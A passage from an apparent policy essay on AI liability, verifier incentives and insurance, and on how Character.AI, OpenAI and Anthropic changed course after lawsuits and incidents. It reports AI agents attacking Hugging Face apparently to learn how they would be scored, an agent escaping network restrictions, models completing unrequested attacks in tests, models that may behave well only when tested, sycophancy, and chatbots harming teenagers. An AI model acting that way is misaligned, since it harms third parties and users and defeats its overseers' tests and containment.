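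OpenAI's support for the bill became public in April. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project said that 90% of the people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that in April the bill was still in the committee that had received it in February. By the end of May, the legislature had passed SB 315, which requires audits.

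The table compares the developer's expected cost under these exchanges, using the earlier model with a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, here assumed to come from misuse. Safety work costing $20 million would cut the chance to 1%. The table also assumes that courts would otherwise make the developer pay for all the harm, that a report costs $1 million, and that a developer that hadn't done the safety work could spend $5 million training its model to pass a weak test.

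| Condition for full protection | Skips the work | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| No protection available | $50 million | $30 million |
| Publish a report | $1 million | $21 million |
| Pass a test that requires the work | $50 million | $20 million |
| Pass a weak test | $5 million | $20 million |

Giving developers liability protection in return for a report is the worst of these trades, because they get the protection whatever the report contains. In this example, the protection removes the whole financial reason to do the work. Even a weak test rules out developers who can't pass it. The RISE Act would make a similar trade for AI used by professionals.

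The exception for recklessness would keep some pressure on developers, because victims could cite a report that disclosed a serious danger. But it would also give developers another reason not to look for such dangers.

Published reports are still useful to researchers and customers. But a state can require them, as California already does under SB 53, so it has little reason to give up victims' rights in exchange for them.

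The good test in the table also has a weakness. Suppose another $4 million would cut the remaining chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, which would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A developer that could still be sued would spend the money, but a certified developer wouldn't unless its verifier insisted. Weil makes this objection to safe harbors in general, arguing that they replace a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the protection.

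Ball's plan could be adjusted to limit this problem. He suggests that full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, or it could withdraw the protection. The second option would restore liability for the $1 billion harm in the example, so the developer would again have a reason to spend the extra $4 million.

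### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

A verifier that needs developers' business has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers it a bribe. Weil compares such verifiers to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling the securities chose and paid the agencies, so the agencies were under pressure to give good ratings. Weil doubts that licensing verifiers would solve the problem for AI, because the government would need much of the expertise it lacked in the first place to tell a good verifier from a lenient one.

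SB 813 lets developers pay their verifiers at market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result, such as a bonus for passing. A developer who dislikes a result can still hire a different verifier the next year.

Verifiers may also depend on developers for access and equipment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. This reliance on OpenAI doesn't mean that METR was lenient, but a small organization without such help might have been unable to investigate at all.

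The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently would help comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, published in 2013.

About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

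Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation between plants), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

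The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who picks and pays them. The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. Honest reports presumably reduced pollution because plants feared the regulator would act on what the reports showed. If AI audits had no consequences, making them more honest might not make models any safer.

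A state could copy much of this system by charging developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself. In Illinois, developers will instead hire their own auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Random assignment would be harder with only a few developers and a few qualified verifiers, especially since many experts have ties to the industry. Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in developers and limiting how many staff can come from the industry.

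The repeat measurements would be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney with a reliable instrument. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun the first team's tests to check whether it had reported the results honestly. But if the model recognized the tests and behaved well only during them, both teams would get the same reassuring results. Gujarat's system would therefore work better against dishonest verifiers than against honest ones misled by a model's behavior during testing.

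### Verifiers who answer to insurers

Weil would keep the private experts but have them answer to the insurers in his compulsory insurance plan. An insurer could assess a model itself or pay an independent firm to do it. Either way, the insurer would lose money on claims if the assessment was too generous.

His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could injure. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers, so he doubts that customers would demand equally strict verifiers.

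He also thinks this would be easier for governments to oversee. Officials would set the minimum amount of insurance and check that insurers could pay, without judging which models are safe. But to choose the minimum, officials would need to estimate how much harm a developer's models could do, and estimates of frontier models' capabilities can vary enormously.

The plan could build on the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Weil thinks an amendment could connect those verifiers to insurance.

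Insurers would have less reason to assess extreme risks accurately. Weil accepts that an insurer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, so each would have a reason to object if a rival hired a lenient verifier.

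Weil argues that verifiers focused on ordinary losses would also reduce extreme risks, because tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring help prevent both. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since better containment might have prevented it and would also help against a more dangerous agent.

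## What have AI developers changed when they were sued, investigated or exposed?

Several episodes since 2024, including the attack on Hugging Face, have put AI developers under legal or public pressure. Character.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic all made changes afterwards. If accountability improves alignment, at least some of those changes should have altered how the models behave, not just who can use them or what warnings they carry. It's harder to tell whether liability caused the changes, because lawsuits, bad publicity and proposed laws tended to come at around the same time.

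### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or personalities invented by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Sewell felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. Garcia alleges that the company did not notify a parent or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

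Character.AI announced its first changes on the day the suit became public. It adjusted its model for minors to reduce the likelihood of suggestive content, reworded its disclaimer that the characters weren't real people, and added a reminder after an hour of chatting. In December, two Texas families sued over harm to children who, according to Fortune (2025), were 11 and 17. Within days, the company announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers.

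Character.AI changed its models' behavior after the first lawsuits, but probably not by enough. In September 2025, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation between the chatbots and accounts registered to children, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups were campaigning against the company and chose which chatbots to test.

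A month later, the company gave up on making open-ended chat safe for minors and decided to end it for them. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that the company cut minors' limit from two hours a day to zero by November 25 and introduced age checks. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing these as "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its peers'.

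The ban restricted minors' access but left the chatbots unchanged for adults. Minors held about 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, though some children had presumably lied about their age. Because most of the lawsuits concerned minors, the company could remove much of its legal risk by giving up about a tenth of its American accounts, the kind of cutback Shavell's theory predicts.

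Besides liability, Character.AI faced pressure from regulators, Congress and the press. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from several chatbot companies about their effects on children. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent described a son who stopped eating, lost 20 pounds and cut himself after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the company announced its own ban. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, saw the company's move as ordinary self-regulation. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, she compared the age checks to the ratings that film and video-game companies adopted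 voluntarily.

Character.AI complied more easily with a demand from Disney. In September 2025, Disney told the company to stop using Disney's characters without permission, and it removed chatbots that imitated Elsa and Darth Vader. A copyright owner can specify exactly what to remove, and anyone can check whether it has been removed, but nobody could give Character.AI a similar list of the sentences that might harm a lonely teenager.

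In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four others, on confidential terms. The Florida court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI a day after the settlements became public. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first state suit over chatbot harm to children. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number. If the allegation is true, the ban on minors had not stopped the chatbots from impersonating professionals.

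### What the bankruptcy leaves for the families

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems alone seem to have been enough to sink the company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the technology site 404 Media took from Adams's court declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost about $4 million even in its best month, before legal fees.

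The lawsuits could still have affected Character.AI by deterring investors who might have covered its losses. 404 Media's Jason Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic survive because they keep raising money. But nobody has shown that investors turned Character.AI down because of the lawsuits.

The company had also stopped developing its own foundation models and started adapting free ones that other companies had published, which Adams said was to cut costs. The switch was probably a bigger change to the underlying technology than anything the company announced in response to a lawsuit.

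Character.AI announced the results of its auction on December 2. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, won the app and the business with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Other benefits bring the bid's value to over $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and the hearing was set for December 7 and 8, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). State attorneys general wanted the hearing postponed by a week, Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

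No one has announced what the families will receive. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported in October that the January settlements were neither final nor paid. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, so $44.7 million in cash would cover 45% to 89% of them. The real share could be lower, because bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders are paid first, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed. It's also unclear how much of the estimate is for injury claims.

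The families probably can't pursue the new owner. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling the assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally leaves old claimants to share the proceeds. The families may do better against Google, which can easily pay. Two months before Garcia sued, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. The two sales would raise less than 2% of that amount.

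This is the judgment-proof problem on a small scale. Disney has agreed to hire at least 60 of Character.AI's employees, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. Much of the company's talent and technology would therefore move to a solvent business, but the old claims against Character.AI would not. The app would go to a company formed in November, and anyone the app injured after that might again be able to collect little in damages.

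The states got one change to the proposed sale. The buyer would originally have received minors' accounts, including conversations about suicide and abuse. After 42 attorneys general objected, the company announced terms that exclude those accounts. The states also want the buyer to improve the app's safety features. Their lawyer, Abigail Ryan, told the judge they didn't want past harms to "start over with a new purchaser", according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

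### ChatGPT after the Raine lawsuit

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

That defense gives a developer a reason to make its model recommend crisis lines often, whether or not this helps. OpenAI can cite the number of referrals in court, but it's much harder to count how often ChatGPT made things worse between those referrals.

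OpenAI made several changes to ChatGPT in the year around the lawsuit.

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively | Public ridicule | Model behavior |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts about possible self-harm | The Raine suit and the FTC's inquiry | Access and warnings |
| October 2025 | Trained GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress | The same, plus press reports of delusions and suicides | Model behavior |
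| January 2026 | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | More wrongful-death suits and new state laws | Access to sensitive content |
| February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from the consumer app | Suits over GPT-4o's design | Which model people could use |

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because users had posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. At that point, no family had sued the company over a death. Concern for reputation can evidently lead a developer to change a model's behavior quickly when the fault is easy to see and restoring the previous version fixes it.

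The October update is better evidence for accountability. OpenAI worked with mental health professionals and reported that the new version behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI designed the test and scored the answers automatically, so the improvement in real use may be smaller. Even a smaller improvement would matter, because OpenAI's data imply that over 1.35 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A better response to 1% of them would reach about 13,500 people each week.

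It's less clear why OpenAI retired GPT-4o. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and developers routinely withdraw old models. But many of the lawsuits involved GPT-4o. OpenAI had already tried to replace it in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because some of them missed its warmth. So some customers wanted the model that plaintiffs later called defective, which weakens the case that the market will reward safer chatbots.

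By November 2025, families had filed four more wrongful-death suits. Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, news outlets reported that eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children. In a more recent suit, a man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. If his claim is true, the chatbot did what its user wanted, so better alignment with users would have made things worse.

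Another suit shows why the remaining failures may be hard to fix. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group representing the family, says that ChatGPT drew 15-year-old Mathias Habib into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. A filter for talk of suicide could easily miss the early part of such a conversation. To prevent such harm, OpenAI would have to train the model to detect when months of abstract discussion are leading a user toward suicide, without making it refuse to discuss philosophy with teenagers.

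No jury seems to have decided a case like these yet. The Habib suit should join the cases that a California judge is handling together. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) notes that settlements may prevent courts from ruling on whether AI companies are liable for what their chatbots say. So far, developers have responded to the risk of a verdict without knowing how large one might be.

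### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

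OpenAI then slowed down. On August 7, it paused any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that didn't meet strengthened controls. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It began releasing Astra on September 3, less than two months after the attack, but kept the model's most advanced hacking abilities off limits to ordinary customers.

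These measures mostly restricted what the company and its customers could do. There is some evidence that the models changed too, since Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test for attacks on unauthorized targets. But Astra did worse than Sol when the British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. It completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulations, compared with 6.3% for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

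The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the British figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model could complete more of them without trying more often. Even so, a jury that heard only about OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra was much safer than its predecessor, the opposite of what it would conclude from the British test alone.

The new controls soon failed. On September 20, an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. By September 25, OpenAI had announced a broader pause of training, testing and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, when agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume the work once it was confident in additional safeguards.

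A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence so far that accountability can make a developer care about alignment, since OpenAI acted on the model's behavior before it had hurt any customer. But if OpenAI trains the model until it passes the same tests, outsiders won't easily be able to tell whether it has become safer.

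### Was it fear of liability?

OpenAI's first pauses came before anyone had publicly sued it or opened a formal inquiry over the attack. Senator Josh Hawley began his investigation in early September, and California sued in November. An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating several AI companies, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role. OpenAI's lawyers would still have expected legal trouble as soon as they learned that its agents were responsible.

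Liability is unlikely to be the main reason OpenAI paused training. The penalties California wants could total only about $400,000, and no developer would stop training its best models for two weeks to avoid a fine of that size. A second, worse attack could have cost far more in damages and lost customers, so the pause made financial sense even if OpenAI didn't fear punishment for the first.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic acted much as OpenAI did, even though its break-ins were smaller and no state had sued over them. This suggests the companies were reacting largely to what they had learned about their models and to each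 other's bad publicity.

Staff may have pushed for the pauses as well. OpenAI employees ran the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and someone had to decide that the results mattered. But there is little public evidence of what employees argued internally, or whether lawyers or researchers made the final decision. At Character.AI, the employees who left seem to have worried mostly about the company's survival.

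In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside the labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* cautiously welcomed this, but acknowledged arguments that the companies might be financially overextended or trying to head off stricter regulation. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He thought markets and lawsuits could handle the dangers. But the companies already faced the risk of lawsuits in July, and that didn't prevent the attack.

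Regulation became a more credible threat after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. The election came too late to explain the summer's pauses, but it will make developers' motives for any further changes even harder to separate.

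### A weaker promise at Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The promise was in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, but not in the new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

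Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives competition as the reason for the change. This is awkward for supporters of liability, because Anthropic had agreed only months earlier to pay $1.5 billion over copyright and so knew that lawsuits could be expensive. But the copyright case concerned books it had already used, and no plaintiff could make it pay for a model that might become dangerous later. Anthropic could lose customers to a rival with a better model within weeks.

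California's SB 53 may have encouraged Anthropic to weaken its promise, because the law penalizes large developers that break their own safety frameworks but lets them promise less. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, and the company paused some training in the summer although the old promise no longer bound it.

Anthropic was franker with investors, warning them in October that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. American securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and doing so makes it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue them. So liability to shareholders led Anthropic to disclose more but didn't oblige it to reduce the danger.

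### Are developers disclosing less?

The results of the families' lawsuits have been less public. The terms of Character.AI's settlements are secret, and a company that settles early can avoid having its internal records come out at trial. During the bankruptcy, the attorneys general complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court hadn't seen. Parents deciding whether to let their children use the app didn't have that information either.

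Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins at the end of July, two weeks after Hugging Face revealed its own. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic was slow either to discover some of them or to disclose them. OpenAI's scandal may have prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins, to disclose them, or both.

OpenAI has so far been more open than the theory predicts. In August it published a technical report on the attack. It also cooperated with METR's investigation and disclosed further incidents in September, when it could expect a lawsuit. It kept publishing unflattering audits after California used some of its disclosures against it, but it had probably planned most of that work before the state sued. A better test will come if a court orders OpenAI to pay because of something it chose to publish.
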